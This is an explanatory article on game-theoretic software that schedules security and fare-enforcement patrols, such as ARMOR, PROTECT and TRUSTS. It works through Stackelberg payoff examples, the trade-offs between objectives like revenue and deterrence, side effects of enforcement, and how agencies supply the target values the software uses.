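# Specifying defender objectives for AI systems that allocate security patrols

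## How patrol software turns target values into a schedule

Patrol-allocation software works out where and when an agency should send its limited patrols, given that an attacker may be watching them. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using such a program in August 2007. Since then, air marshals, the Coast Guard, airport security staff, transit deputies and wildlife rangers have used or tested others. All came from the research group of the computer scientist Milind Tambe, first at the University of Southern California and later at Harvard. In most of these programs, the agency assigns numbers to how good or bad an attack on each place would be, the software calculates how often to guard each place assuming an attacker has studied the patrols, and a random draw turns those frequencies into a roster.

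The defender is the agency, or the software acting for it. The attacker may be a terrorist, a poacher or a passenger without a ticket. The defender's objective is the quantity that the software maximises. An agency's wishes affect the schedule only through the numbers in that objective, or through limits and edits that staff add by hand.

### Why agencies randomise their patrols

Agencies have too few patrols for the places they must protect. Los Angeles airport has six roads leading in and eight terminals, and the police could not staff checkpoints on every road or put dog teams in every terminal at once, Tambe told Lo in *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*. The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers in plain clothes on passenger flights, has the same problem on a far larger scale. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) report in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning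 for the LAX Airport Police* that the service has thousands of marshals to cover tens of thousands of commercial flights a day.

Patrol schedules are randomized because an attacker may watch them before choosing a target. If an agency ranked its targets by importance and guarded only the top of the list every day, someone who watched for a month would learn that the lower-ranked targets were always open. Without the risk of surveillance, that fixed schedule would work well enough, even with too few patrols to cover every target. When the Los Angeles police adopted the software, the threat that worried them most was a vehicle bomb, and they wanted to defeat the surveillance that might precede it.

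People who try to be unpredictable tend to fall into patterns. Before 2007 the airport's officers rotated their checkpoints in a cycle and added random changes. Jain and colleagues studied the old schedules and found that no checkpoint ever stayed on the same road two days running, so anyone who saw one on a road on Monday could count on finding none there on Tuesday. The U.S. Coast Guard reports that the people who scheduled its harbour patrols also fell into patterns in times, routes and activities.

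Choosing targets uniformly at random would remove patterns from the schedule, but it would send as many patrols, on average, to a minor target as to a major one. Weighting the probabilities in proportion to each target's value is better, but an attacker will study those probabilities and attack whichever target they leave most attractive. The software has to account for that response when it sets the probabilities, before anyone publishes a roster.

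### The security game

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. The defender is the leader and the attacker is the follower, because patrols take place in plain view day after day.

Planning assumes that the attacker knows the policy, meaning the odds of each patrol but not tomorrow's draw. Committing to those odds can help the defender. Pita, Jain and colleagues, in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, give a small abstract game in which the leader gets 2 if both players move at once. If the leader instead commits to playing each of two actions half the time, the follower's best reply changes and the leader gets 3.5. Committing to one fixed action may not help, and in rock, paper, scissors it guarantees a loss.

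The model contains a list of targets, such as roads, terminals or flights, and a smaller number of patrols. Each target has four payoffs, which measure how good or bad an attack there would be for the defender and for the attacker, with the target covered and with it uncovered. In an example from Jain and colleagues, an attack on a covered target is worth 5 to the defender and −10 to the attacker, and an attack on an uncovered one is worth −20 to the defender and 30 to the attacker. One side's gain need not equal the other's loss, since a terrorist whom the police catch at a checkpoint may still value the publicity.

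Two assumptions keep the model simple. The first is that coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker at the target in question. The second is that the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether a patrol covers it. If an attack on terminal 1 succeeds, for example, the loss is the same whether the dog team was in terminal 2 or terminal 3. The second assumption greatly reduces the computation, because three dog teams can be placed in eight terminals in 56 ways, but the software needs only the probability that each terminal has a team, which is eight numbers, to compute either side's payoff. It also means that, in this basic form, the objective can't penalize a patrol for delaying travellers or credit it for catching a car thief.

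Write *c* for a target's coverage probability, the chance that a patrol protects it at a given time. If the attacker strikes there, the defender's expected payoff is

*c* · U(covered) + (1 − *c*) · U(uncovered)

and the attacker's expected payoff has the same form with the attacker's own two numbers. For the illustration above, coverage half the time gives the defender 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−20) = −7.5 and the attacker 10. The attacker's expected gain falls to zero only at 75% coverage.

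An attacker who knows every target's coverage can do this sum for each of them and pick the highest. That choice is the attacker's best response. The defender, anticipating it, looks for the coverage that leaves the best result after the attacker has chosen. The deployed game-theoretic systems took as their solution a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which is a coverage plan and an attacker's response that meet three conditions:

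1. The attacker strikes a target with the highest expected payoff to the attacker, given the coverage.
2. If several targets tie for highest, the attacker strikes the one that is best for the defender.
3. No other coverage plan would give the defender more, given that the attacker responds in this way.

### Two targets and one patrol

Suppose the defender has one patrol and two targets, A and B. The attacker's payoff is 8 at A or 4 at B if the target is uncovered, and −2 at A or −1 at B if the patrol is there. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's.

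If the patrol spends a share *c* of its time at A and 1 − *c* at B, the attacker expects 8 − 10*c* from A and 5*c* − 1 from B.

| Time at A | Attacker expects at A | Attacker expects at B | Attacker's choice | Defender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −2 | 4 | B | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.5 | A | 3 |
| 67% | 1.33 | 2.33 | B | 2.33 |
| 60% | 2 | 2 | Either | 2 |

If the defender always guards A, the more valuable target, the attacker hits B and the defender loses 4. An even split has an expected loss of 3, because A is then guarded too little for its value. The third row divides patrol time in proportion to each target's value when uncovered, so A gets twice as much time as B, which is too much. When the patrol spends 60% of its time at A, the attacker expects to gain 2 from either target. Shifting time away from either one would raise the attacker's expected gain there above 2, so 60% is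 the best the defender can do with one patrol.

The tie at 60% is harmless here because the defender loses 2 either way, but a tie can matter when the defender's payoffs differ between targets. *Game Theory for Security*, by Tambe, Jain and colleagues, gives an example with two targets. The attacker's payoffs are the same at both, −1 if the target is covered and 1 if it is uncovered. The defender gets 10 if the first target is attacked while covered and 0 if it is uncovered. At the second target, the defender gets 0 and −10. With one patrol, the best coverage is 50/50, which leaves the attacker indifferent. The defender then expects 5 from an attack on the first target and −5 from an attack on the second. Under the second condition of the equilibrium, the attacker is assumed to choose the first target, so the defender's payoff is 5.

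The usual justification for the seemingly optimistic assumption that ties break in the defender's favour is that the defender can get nearly the same result with a small change in coverage. If the defender shifts one percentage point of coverage from the first target to the second, the attacker strictly prefers the first, and the defender expects 4.9. A smaller shift gives 4.99, and so on. If ties instead break against the defender, no best plan exists, because every smaller shift improves on the last but the limit itself scores −5. The strong version, in which ties favour the defender, always has a solution. However, the justification assumes that the attacker can tell 49% coverage from 51%, which a person counting patrol cars from a distance may not be able to do. The later Coast Guard system replaced the assumption of a perfectly rational attacker with quantal response, a model in which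 better targets draw more attacks but not all of them.

If the agency decides that a successful attack on B would be much worse than it had thought, and that the attacker would gain accordingly, the attacker's payoff at an uncovered B might rise from 4 to 9. The attacker's expectation at B then becomes 10*c* − 1, and the two targets balance at 45% for A and 55% for B. With nothing else changed, the patrol now spends more than half its time at B, previously the lesser target. The defender's expected loss is 3.5, compared with 5 under the old 60/40 split.

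It matters whose payoff changes. If the defender's loss at an uncovered B rises to 9 but the attacker's gain there stays at 4, the solution remains 60/40, because the split in this game comes from the attacker's indifference and the attacker's payoffs haven't changed. The defender now relies more on the tie-breaking rule, since it would lose 5 from an attack on B and still only 2 from an attack on A. An agency that wants more protection for a place it cares more about may therefore have to make a claim about the attacker's preferences as well as its own.

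The fielded systems put both kinds of judgement into the payoffs, which the agencies' own experts supplied. Pita and colleagues give the example of two places, one where an attack would do economic damage and another where it could kill people, and say the second should get more protection. They claim that the Los Angeles software makes the best use of a fixed number of officers and dogs, "assuming the rewards are accurately modeled".

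### From probabilities to a roster

A problem with two targets can be solved by hand, but with thousands of flights the agency needs a solver, a general-purpose optimisation program. One way to picture its task is to take each target in turn and consider only the coverage plans that leave no other target more attractive to the attacker. The solver finds the plan in each group that is best for the defender, then compares these plans across all targets and keeps the best. In the two-target example, attacking A is the attacker's best response only while the patrol spends 60% of its time there or less. Within that range, more time at A is better for the defender, so the best plan is 60%. Attacking B is the best response only when the patrol spends 60% or more of its time at A, and the best plan in that range is also 60%.

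The real programs handle all these comparisons in a single calculation, subject to the number of patrols available. They can also allow for several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs. The agency gives each type a probability, say 20% for a well-financed terrorist group and 80% for an amateur, and the objective becomes the defender's average result across types, weighted by those probabilities. Each type still picks its own best target. Jain and colleagues' solver took under 15 minutes on a week of real flights between the United States and one foreign region, with 2,571 flights, up to 500 marshals and made-up payoffs.

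The result is a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over complete patrol plans, and the last step is to draw a plan from it at random. In the two-target example, this could be done by rolling a ten-sided die, with one to six sending the patrol to A and seven to ten sending it to B. A week's schedule might be A, B, B, A, A, A, B. The patrol repeats the previous day's target 52% of the time, whereas the old Los Angeles rotation never did. An observer who watches for a year will learn the 60/40 split but still won't know where the patrol will be the next day.

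When there are several patrols, the software has to choose a complete plan at random. If it made a separate random choice for each of eight terminals, it would sometimes assign five dog teams when the police had only three. The chosen plan might put teams in terminals 1, 3 and 6 on one day and in 2, 4 and 6 on the next. A terminal's coverage probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the plans that include it.

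Travel restricts the plans further. Jain and colleagues give an example with one air marshal and three flights, in which the only possible tours are flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3. No mixture of these tours can cover flights 1 and 3 half the time each and leave flight 2 uncovered, because both tours include flight 2. The solver therefore needs the list of possible tours before it sets the probabilities. Otherwise, it can assign coverage that no marshal could carry out.

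At Los Angeles International Airport, the program solves a separate game for each time slot of each day, because passenger numbers and other conditions change the payoffs. The officer on duty sees a calendar, boxes for the number of teams and a button marked "Generate Schedule", but not the games or their payoffs. The roster appears as a spreadsheet with a row for each hour and a column for each terminal. Officers can add constraints and run the program again, or edit the roster directly.

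### The deployed systems

Six systems recur in the literature. The start dates in the table mix full operation with pilots and trials.

| System | Agency | Start | What it schedules | What the objective counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police | August 2007 | Road checkpoints; dog patrols in terminals | Expected payoff from an attack on a road or terminal, averaged over attacker types |
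| IRIS | Federal Air Marshal Service | Pilot, October 2009 | Marshals on international flights | Expected payoff from an attack on a flight |
| GUARDS | Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Trials by December 2009 | Airport security activities other than passenger screening | Expected payoff across many kinds of threat |
| PROTECT | Coast Guard, Boston | April 2011 | Boat patrols: start times, sites and activities | Expected payoff from an attack on port infrastructure |
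| TRUSTS | Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, on the Metro | Trials by about 2012 | Ticket inspections on trains and at stations | Revenue from fares and fines |
| PAWS | Wildlife rangers in several countries | Field trials before 2020 | Suggested patrol areas | Predicted risk of poaching |

Two of these programs, TRUSTS and PAWS, differ in kind from the rest. TRUSTS maximises total revenue from tickets and fines. The Los Angeles Metro had no barriers that forced riders to pay, about 300,000 people used it daily, and fare evasion cost an estimated $5.6 million a year. Riders judge the chance of an inspection and decide whether to buy a ticket. PAWS, short for Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, is chiefly a forecasting tool that uses logs of past patrols to predict where illegal activity is likely. SMART, the partnership behind a widely used ranger program of the same name, describes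 a trial in Belize in which PAWS made these predictions on a grid of one-kilometre squares. Harvard SEAS's *Outsmarting poachers* (2019) presents the forecasts as a way to help rangers patrol more efficiently.

No agency appears to have confirmed publicly in 2025 or 2026 that it still runs any of the six. The latest account of ARMOR in use dates from around 2012, when Tambe told Lo that the system was still operating after five years and that its passenger data needed updating. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues report in *Security Applications* that GUARDS had trials at the Pittsburgh and Los Angeles airports by December 2009. When Lo interviewed Tambe, his group had delivered a prototype and was waiting for the TSA to say what came next. TRUSTS was still in testing when Tambe and colleagues wrote their overview around the same time.

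In Boston, PROTECT divided the port into nine patrol areas and produced a randomised schedule for 60 days, Defense Media Network reported. Business Insider's *Coast Guard Uses Game Theory To Protect New York City* (2013) covered patrols in New York. In an undated statement, the Coast Guard wrote that Station Boston "continues using PROTECT" and that tests were under way in New York and in Los Angeles and Long Beach, with a release to the whole service to follow. The statement is probably more than a decade old, because its opening text also appears in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012).

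The best official evidence for any of the security systems concerns IRIS and comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016) reports that the service's officials said they used the program to randomise coverage of international flights. The process they described gives the software a smaller role than the research papers suggest. Staff first decided what share of flights to cover for each country and airport, then selected flights, and then ran the program to check that the pattern was not predictable. In March 2018 the service began giving priority to covering as many flights as possible with passengers who matched intelligence-based screening rules. GAO recorded that the service was reviewing its approach again by November 2020. Sherman (2024), in *Federal Air Marshal Service*, described the same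 changes to a House subcommittee and did not mention IRIS. It is unclear whether the service still uses the program or dropped it years ago.

The evidence of current use is strongest for PAWS, but it is indirect. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) reported that PAWS's developers built it into the SMART software after field tests in Uganda and Cambodia. SMART is still in use. Rangers in Vietnam's Pu Mat forest carry it on patrol, according to Mongabay's *Tech helps Vietnam rangers turn the tide on poaching* (2026), and in October 2025 its partnership formed an alliance with EarthRanger, another conservation platform, according to WCS's *The SMART Partnership and EarthRanger Announce New Global Alliance to Transform Conservation* (2025). But rangers were using SMART to log patrols long before it included any forecasts, and a park that runs it today may never have turned PAWS on.

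## Choosing what the patrols should achieve

An agency has to decide what to measure before it can put numbers on its targets. The airport, flight and port systems measure the expected loss from one attack, while TRUSTS, the Los Angeles Metro program, measures revenue. An agency could also count the offenders it catches, and wildlife park managers would like to count the animals they protect. Each of these aims could give the same officers a very different schedule.

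### One attack or thousands of offences

If there is only one attack, the defender can lose only at the target the attacker picks. Suppose the two-target example had a third target, C, worth 1.5 to the attacker if no patrol is there. Under the 60/40 split, A and B are each worth 2 to the attacker, so the attacker won't choose C and the best plan never sends a patrol there. That plan makes sense against a terrorist cell that will strike once, but it would be a bad one against pickpockets, because many of them work at the same time and some would settle for C.

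The basic model also assumes that an attack will happen. If the defender in the original example had two patrols and kept one at A and one at B all day, the attacker would expect −2 at A and −1 at B, and the model would predict an attack on B. A real attacker would probably not attack at all. Modellers can fix this by giving the attacker the option of doing nothing, worth 0, so that a schedule gets credit for deterring an attack altogether.

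Park managers presumably want as many animals as possible to survive, but rangers can't observe the deaths they prevent. Rangers who go where the PAWS forecast is highest are using predicted poaching as a stand-in for those deaths. Unless someone adds weights for species, a snare set for a common pig counts as much as one set for a rare cat. A high forecast also doesn't show that a patrol there would save any animals.

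### How TRUSTS equates deterrence with revenue

Fare evasion involves many people committing small offences, so *TRUSTS*, by Yin, Jiang and colleagues, judges patrols by the total amount that all riders pay. It models riders as daily commuters who take a fixed route at a fixed time. The paper cites a survey in which more than 82% of riders used the system at least three days a week, often enough to learn how often inspectors turn up. In the model, riders have already decided to travel, know the exact chance of an inspection on their trip, and care only about money, so they buy a ticket if it costs less than the expected fine.

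A patrol is a path through the train timetable, limited to a set number of hours. On each leg, the officers either ride a train and check its passengers or stay at a station and check people as they leave. The simulations assume ten checks a minute. They also assume that officers can check at most half the passengers on any one leg, because they can't change cars while the train is moving. The chances of inspection on successive legs add up, since officers don't check the same passenger twice. A trip with a 0.5% chance of inspection on one leg and 0.4% on the next has a 0.9% chance overall.

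Each rider then pays

min(fare, fine × chance of inspection)

and the program looks for the mix of patrols that makes the total as large as possible. Ticket sales and fines both bring the government money, which is the reason Yin and colleagues give for maximising their sum. Their stated aim is to "deter fare evasion and hence maximize revenue".

That "hence" holds when revenue reaches its upper limit. With a $1.50 fare, no schedule can raise more than $1.50 a rider, and a schedule that persuades everyone to buy a ticket raises that amount. Below that limit, revenue is a poor guide to deterrence. The table below is for a hypothetical line with 100,000 riders, a $1.50 fare, a $100 fine and the same chance of inspection for everyone, where riders buy a ticket if the expected fine equals the fare.

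| Chance of inspection | Riders who evade | Revenue per rider | Riders checked | Evaders caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | All | $0.70 | 700 | 700 |
| 1.4% | All | $1.40 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 1.5% | None | $1.50 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 3.0% | None | $1.50 | 3,000 | 0 |

Raising the inspection rate from 1.4% to 1.5% increases revenue by 7% and reduces fare evasion from all riders to none. If the Sheriff's Department cares about evasion for its own sake, perhaps because paying riders resent it, an objective based only on revenue leaves out nearly all of the benefit.

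The program can even choose the plan with more evasion. Suppose officers can divide 2.8 percentage points of inspection probability between two equal groups of riders. If each group gets 1.4%, everyone evades and revenue averages $1.40 per rider. If one group gets 1.5% and the other 1.3%, half the riders pay, and revenue still averages $1.40. But if the uneven plan requires a little more walking between platforms, so that the second group gets only 1.2%, its revenue falls to $1.35 and the program picks the plan under which everyone evades.

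The published simulations show the same gap, though less starkly. Yin and colleagues used real timetables and passenger counts for four lines, with one patrol unit on each. On the Red Line, a four-hour patrol raised $1.22 a rider, or 81.3% of the maximum, yet 38% of riders preferred to evade. That share is too low by the model's own rule, because Yin and colleagues counted only riders with an expected fine below $1.30. They classed those between $1.30 and $1.70 as indifferent, although anyone below $1.50 would save money by evading. A seven-hour patrol cut the share who preferred evasion to about 7%.

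The Green Line reached $1.48 a rider with four hours of patrol. The difference from the Red Line is mostly due to ridership. At ten checks a minute, officers can check at most 2,400 people in four hours, which is 1.6% of the Red Line's 150,000 daily riders but 6% of the Green Line's 38,000.

### The fine that riders expect

The $1.50 fare was the actual fare at the time, but the $100 fine was a modelling choice. The legal fine was $200, and Yin and colleagues note that officers could let evaders off with a warning. With a $200 fine, riders would start to pay at a 0.75% chance of inspection, half the level in the table. The model should use the average penalty for getting caught, which depends on how often officers give warnings as well as on the legal fine.

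In Los Angeles, officers now remove far more evaders than they fine. The September 2025 figures in LA Metro's *Monthly Update on Public Safety* (2025) include 216 citations for fare evasion and a total of about 3,960 removals from stations, trains and buses. *LA Metro Fare Evasion* (Kim, 2026) gives the adult fine as $75 and reports that in September 2026 staff issued 696 violation notices and ejected 11,896 people for breaking Metro's rules, 37% of them in connection with fare evasion.

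If one in twenty caught evaders is fined $75 and the rest are not fined, the average fine is $3.75. With a $1.50 fare, officers would have to catch evaders on 40% of their trips before the fine alone made a ticket worth buying. Removal is also a penalty, because the rider loses a trip, and it may now account for most of the deterrence. But it brings Metro no money at the time, so revenue is no longer a natural measure of deterrence when removal, rather than a fine, is the main penalty.

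An early trial also casts doubt on the model's assumptions about riders. In January 2012, one unit carried out a four-hour patrol on the Red Line on each of two days. The officers made 851 checks and cited 41 evaders. They made fewer than two checks a minute, while the model assumes ten. At that pace, a four-hour patrol reaches about 0.3% of the day's riders, the average expected fine is about 28 cents, and the model predicts that nearly everyone would evade. Yet the officers cited fewer than 5% of the people they checked. Other patrols were probably inspecting tickets too, and two days is little evidence, but many riders seem to pay for reasons the model leaves out.

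### Fewer evaders, or cheaper tickets

An operator could ask for the fewest evaders instead of the most revenue. *Fare Evasion in Transit Networks* (Correa, Harks and colleagues, 2014) keeps the revenue objective but notes that Borndörfer and colleagues had also studied this alternative. In the two-group example, the 1.5% and 1.3% plan does better on this measure, because half the riders pay. The measure has its own flaw, since a plan that never inspected the second group would score just as well.

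Correa and colleagues model riders who are harder to catch than those in TRUSTS. Their evaders can take a longer route to avoid inspectors, and in one version they change route after an inspection, because the fine includes a ticket for the rest of the trip. In another version the operator sets fares as well as inspections, so it can make each fare just low enough that buying a ticket costs no more than the best way of evading. *Incentive-compatible public transportation fares with random inspection* (2022) instead takes the inspections as given and looks for the highest fares at which riders still pay.

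For the table's second row, this approach would cut the fare to $1.40 and leave inspections at 1.4%. Everyone would buy a ticket, so there would be no fines, and revenue would still be $1.40 a rider. TRUSTS can't find that solution because it can only move officers around.

### Counting the people caught

Evaluators like to measure catches because they are easy to count. The field trial of a later transit system, for example, compared schedules by captures per half hour. But maximising catches can work against deterrence. In the fare table, catches peak at an inspection rate of 1.4% and drop to zero at 1.5%, when riders start to pay. A program that maximised catches would keep inspections rare enough for evasion to stay worthwhile.

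Counts of recorded offences have a similar weakness when officers discover most of the offences by looking for them. According to Crosstown's *‘Public safety surge’ on Metro trains brings more crime reports* (2025), the rate of "crimes against society" on the Metro, a category covering trespassing, drug and weapons offences, rose by more than 800% between August 2023 and August 2024. LA Metro attributes the rise to extra policing that began in May 2024. Recorded trespassing in the first nine months of the year rose from 848 cases in 2023 to 4,075 in 2024, then fell to 1,801 in 2025. Trespassing itself is unlikely to have changed that much.

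A program designed to minimise that count could do well by keeping officers away from trespassers, while one designed to maximise arrests would send them wherever trespassers were easiest to find. Violent crime is a safer measure, because victims and witnesses report much of it whether or not a patrol is nearby. Crosstown reports that violent crime on the rail lines, adjusted for ridership, fell by 15.5% from 2023 to 2024, a drop that a Metro committee credited to the surge.

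### When an agency has several aims

The Sheriff's Department had to worry about fare evaders, ordinary criminals and terrorists at once. Brown, An and colleagues suggest in *An Extended Study on Multi-Objective Security Games* that the three groups may favour different stations. Evaders may like crowds, where a check is less likely, while thieves may prefer quiet stations with fewer officers, and terrorists may look for places with economic or cultural significance. The harm each group can do differs even more. Fare evaders cost the system revenue. Metro also recorded 1,216 serious crimes in 2010, from petty theft to homicide, and an attack on a train could kill large numbers of people.

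One way to combine such aims is to give each a weight and add them up, as ARMOR does with attacker types. Someone must then express a lost fare, a stolen phone and a death in the same unit. The method also returns a single schedule, so the people who choose the weights never see what they gave up. Brown and colleagues say that ARMOR, IRIS, GUARDS and PROTECT all used one objective because methods for handling more did not yet exist, even though their agencies may have had several aims.

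In a multi-objective security game, a single coverage plan faces every attacker type, and the defender gets a separate score for each type. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of plans that no other plan dominates. From a plan on the frontier, the defender can improve one score only by worsening another.

Brown and colleagues illustrate this with two unnamed objectives. The table shows their numbers, with the objectives labeled "fares" and "crime". Higher scores are better on both.

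| Plan | Fares | Crime | Change from the plan above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | |
| 2 | 80 | 25 | Fares −20, crime +15 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | Fares −20, crime +35 |
| 4 | 30 | 70 | Fares −30, crime +10 |
| 5 | 10 | 75 | Fares −20, crime +5 |

A plan that scored 60 on fares and 40 on crime would be off the frontier, because plan 3 does as well on fares and better on crime. To build the list, the program first maximises the fares score alone, which gives plan 1. It then requires a crime score at least 5 points higher than plan 1's and maximises fares again, which gives plan 2. It keeps raising the requirement in this way until no plan can meet it. When several plans tie on fares, it takes the one with the best crime score. The step of 5 is adjustable, and a smaller step gives a longer list. Brown and colleagues prove that for any frontier plan the program skips, the list contains one that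 is worse by no more than the step on any score.

Plan 2 shows why the list can be more useful than a set of weights. With equal weights, plan 3 wins with a total of 120. If fares count three times as much as crime, plan 1 wins with 310. Plan 2 can't win under any weights. It beats plan 1 only if crime has at least 4/3 the weight of fares, and it beats plan 3 only if fares have at least 7/4 the weight of crime. These conditions can't both hold. An agency that wanted some protection from crime for a modest loss in fares might well prefer plan 2, which it would see on the list but never get by adjusting weights.

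The agency, not the software, chooses among these plans. The Sheriff's Department told the researchers that it would rather pick from a set of alternatives than receive a single answer. A model of the Los Angeles rail system with 70 stations, 14 patrols and three objectives produced a list of 100 plans. Brown and colleagues tried several kinds of chart for the list and settled on a scatter plot that shows two scores by position and the third by colour. The chart shows the trade-offs, but a commander still has to decide how much protection from terrorism to give up for ticket revenue.

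The Multi-Operation Patrol Scheduling System (MOPSS), which the department later tried in the field, dropped the shared frontier, although Brown and Tambe worked on both approaches. In *Security Games in the Field*, Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues (2014) argue that the three threats require models of the adversary that are too different to combine in a multi-objective game or a weighted average over attacker types. MOPSS solves a separate game for each threat. In the crime game, for instance, offenders are opportunists who respond to the officers present and the opportunities at each station.

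Separate games are easier to make realistic, but the department must still decide how many officers each operation gets, which is the same trade-off in another form. Separate games also don't account for the overlap between operations. Officers sent to check tickets on the 2012 Red Line patrols also arrested three people for felonies. The TRUSTS objective doesn't count those arrests as a benefit, and it treats them as slightly harmful because they cut the patrols short.

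### Costs that the objective leaves out

A Pareto frontier covers only the aims included in the model. In all the versions above, the scores depend on what offenders do, and checking a rider who has paid does not worsen the score. The last row of the fare table has 1,500 more checks than the row above it and the same revenue, so TRUSTS rates the two equally. In the 2012 trial, 810 of the 851 checks ended without a citation. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Delle Fave and colleagues report how long the checks held people up.

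A ticket check can lead to an arrest. Mass Transit's *L.A. Metro sees drop in most crime rates in 2025* reports about 500,000 fare card inspections that year and more than 2,300 arrests, including some of people whose outstanding warrants came up during an inspection. The public may welcome those arrests, but a schedule that doubles the number of inspections also increases encounters with the police, and the revenue objective doesn't count these encounters as either a benefit or a cost.

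The best-documented dispute over these drawbacks in Los Angeles concerns race. In November 2016, the Labor/Community Strategy Center, an activist group, filed a federal civil rights complaint against Metro and the Sheriff's Department. LAist's *Feds investigating Metro fare enforcement after discrimination complaint* reports the group's figures for 2012 to 2015, when black riders made up 19% of passengers and received half of the fare citations. The group also found that black riders made up nearly 60% of arrests between 2009 and 2016, according to Streetsblog L.A.'s *Strategy Center Files Lawsuit Seeking Arrest Citation and Deployment Data from Metro* (2017). Many of the citations and arrests were along the Blue Line, which runs through South Los Angeles.

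Metro replied that its officers check every passenger, so they can't be singling anyone out. The U.S. Department of Transportation investigated for nearly a year and closed the case with no findings, according to LA Metro's *U.S. Department of Transportation Closes Investigation of Metro Civil Rights Complaint* (2017). By then Metro had moved most fare checks from the police to civilian staff. In a later statement about new policies against biased policing, LA Metro said it had found evidence that racial bias might have been a factor in citations. The policies, which the board adopted in March 2023, cover where Metro deploys its officers as well as how the officers behave.

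No public evidence connects TRUSTS with these disparities, and the group's figures start three years before the trials. The dispute still matters for the choice of objective, because a policy of checking everyone on a train doesn't determine which trains officers board. If patrols concentrate on a line that black riders use more than others do, black riders will get more citations even if officers treat all passengers alike. For the same reason, comparing citations with systemwide ridership can't show whether officers were biased.

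A scheduling program can create such differences without anyone intending them. The TRUSTS simulations assigned one patrol unit to each line, regardless of the line's size. At ten checks a minute, a Green Line rider could therefore face about four times the inspection rate of a Red Line rider.

Crime data can make the problem worse. MOPSS set its crime patrols by converting crime statistics into coverage for each station. If such statistics include offences that officers find on patrol, like trespassing, officers will record more crime at stations with more patrols, and the next schedule will assign those stations even more. Metro's public safety advisory committee voted to oppose predictive policing technologies, according to Advancement Project California's *LA Metro Public Safety Advisory Committee Update*.

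An agency can account for a side effect by subtracting a penalty for it in the objective. To reduce the burden on officers, Yin and colleagues subtracted a small penalty each time a patrol switched trains or moved between a train and a platform. This cut the average number of switches from between 19 and 27 to fewer than ten, with a 3% loss of revenue. A penalty for checking riders who have paid would work the same way, and any penalty above zero would rule out the surplus checks in the last row of the fare table.

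A limit on unequal enforcement may be easier to defend than a weight on it in the objective. An agency could require, for example, that no line's inspection rate be more than twice another's. Such limits can weaken deterrence, however. In the two-group example, requiring strictly equal rates would force the plan with a 1.4% rate for each group, under which every rider evades.

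## Obtaining target values from the agency

Once an agency has chosen an aim, it has to put numbers on its targets. In a program that measures the loss from an attack, these numbers are the four payoffs for each target. Modellers get them from experts, a process they call elicitation. In 2009, Pita and colleagues wrote that a game on the scale of the air marshals' might need hundreds of thousands of parameters, and that building the model was still very labour-intensive.

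ARMOR, PROTECT, IRIS and GUARDS each got their values in a different way, mainly because they covered such different numbers of targets.

| System | Targets | Who supplied the values | What changed between schedules | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | About ten | Airport police and other experts | Teams available, days, time slots | The payoff formulas |
| PROTECT | Sites in nine areas of a port | A contracted firm of risk analysts | Little; staff could reuse saved inputs | The values of real sites |
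| IRIS | Thousands of flights a week | The air marshal service's experts | The list of flights and any special risks | The calculation of flight risk |
| GUARDS | Areas in each of more than 400 airports | TSA headquarters and each airport | Little from day to day | The formula for area values |

### Ten targets at an airport

In *IRIS*, Tsai, Rathi and colleagues report that experts working on ARMOR specified four payoffs for each of ten targets. Forty numbers is manageable, but police officers don't normally think in payoffs. According to Tambe and Ordonez in *Better Security via Randomization*, the checkpoint program needed officers to estimate the traffic on each road and its effect on the chance of catching an attacker, how much an attacker would want each target, how bad getting caught would be for the attacker, and which types of attacker were likely. The developers then converted these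 estimates into payoffs.

Traffic is a good example of the conversion. Suppose catching an attacker is worth 5 to the defender and a successful attack is worth −20. If a checkpoint on a quiet road would stop an attacker 80% of the time, the defender's expected payoff from an attack there when the checkpoint is in place is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−20) = 0. On a busy road, where officers can search few of the cars, the checkpoint might work only 25% of the time. The payoff is then −13.75, which isn't much better than the −20 without a checkpoint. A wrong estimate of traffic can therefore distort the schedule as much as a wrong estimate of damage.

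Because the payoffs change with conditions at the airport, re-entering them for every schedule would have been slow and error-prone. The experts therefore gave the developers formulas that calculate payoffs from conditions such as passenger load, the cost of the infrastructure and the publicity an attacker would gain. Jain and colleagues report that the developers computed the payoffs in advance for a wide range of conditions and stored them, so the program can look up the right ones for any day. The drawback is that the officers who make the schedules may not notice when the data behind the payoffs go out of date, as ARMOR's passenger data eventually did.

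The police can add new intelligence to the model in two main ways. If they think an attack on a certain target has become more likely, they can raise its payoff. If they learn of a group with different preferences, they can add an attacker type.

These changes can have very different effects. In the two-target example, suppose a report points to B. Raising the attacker's gain at an uncovered B from 4 to 6 moves the best split from 60/40 to about 53/47. Suppose the police instead add a second attacker type that is the mirror image of the first, with a gain of 8 at an uncovered B and 4 at an uncovered A, and give it a 20% chance. The best split stays at 60/40 until that chance passes 50%, and then it jumps to 40/60. An officer who added the new type and saw no change in coverage might reasonably think the program was broken.

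When police raise a payoff because an attack seems more likely, they should normally raise the attacker's payoff rather than the defender's, because a more likely attack is not necessarily more damaging.

### A port valued by contractors

The Coast Guard hired a firm of risk analysts to value the targets in Boston's port. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) reports that the firm considered economic damage, injuries and deaths.

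PROTECT also needed an effectiveness value for each activity a boat crew could carry out, because a crew that searches around a pier protects it more than one that only passes by. The developers based this value on the activity's duration, reasoning that a longer activity is more likely to catch an attacker. They used it to weight the average of the payoffs for a failed and a successful attack, as the chance of interception was used in the checkpoint example.

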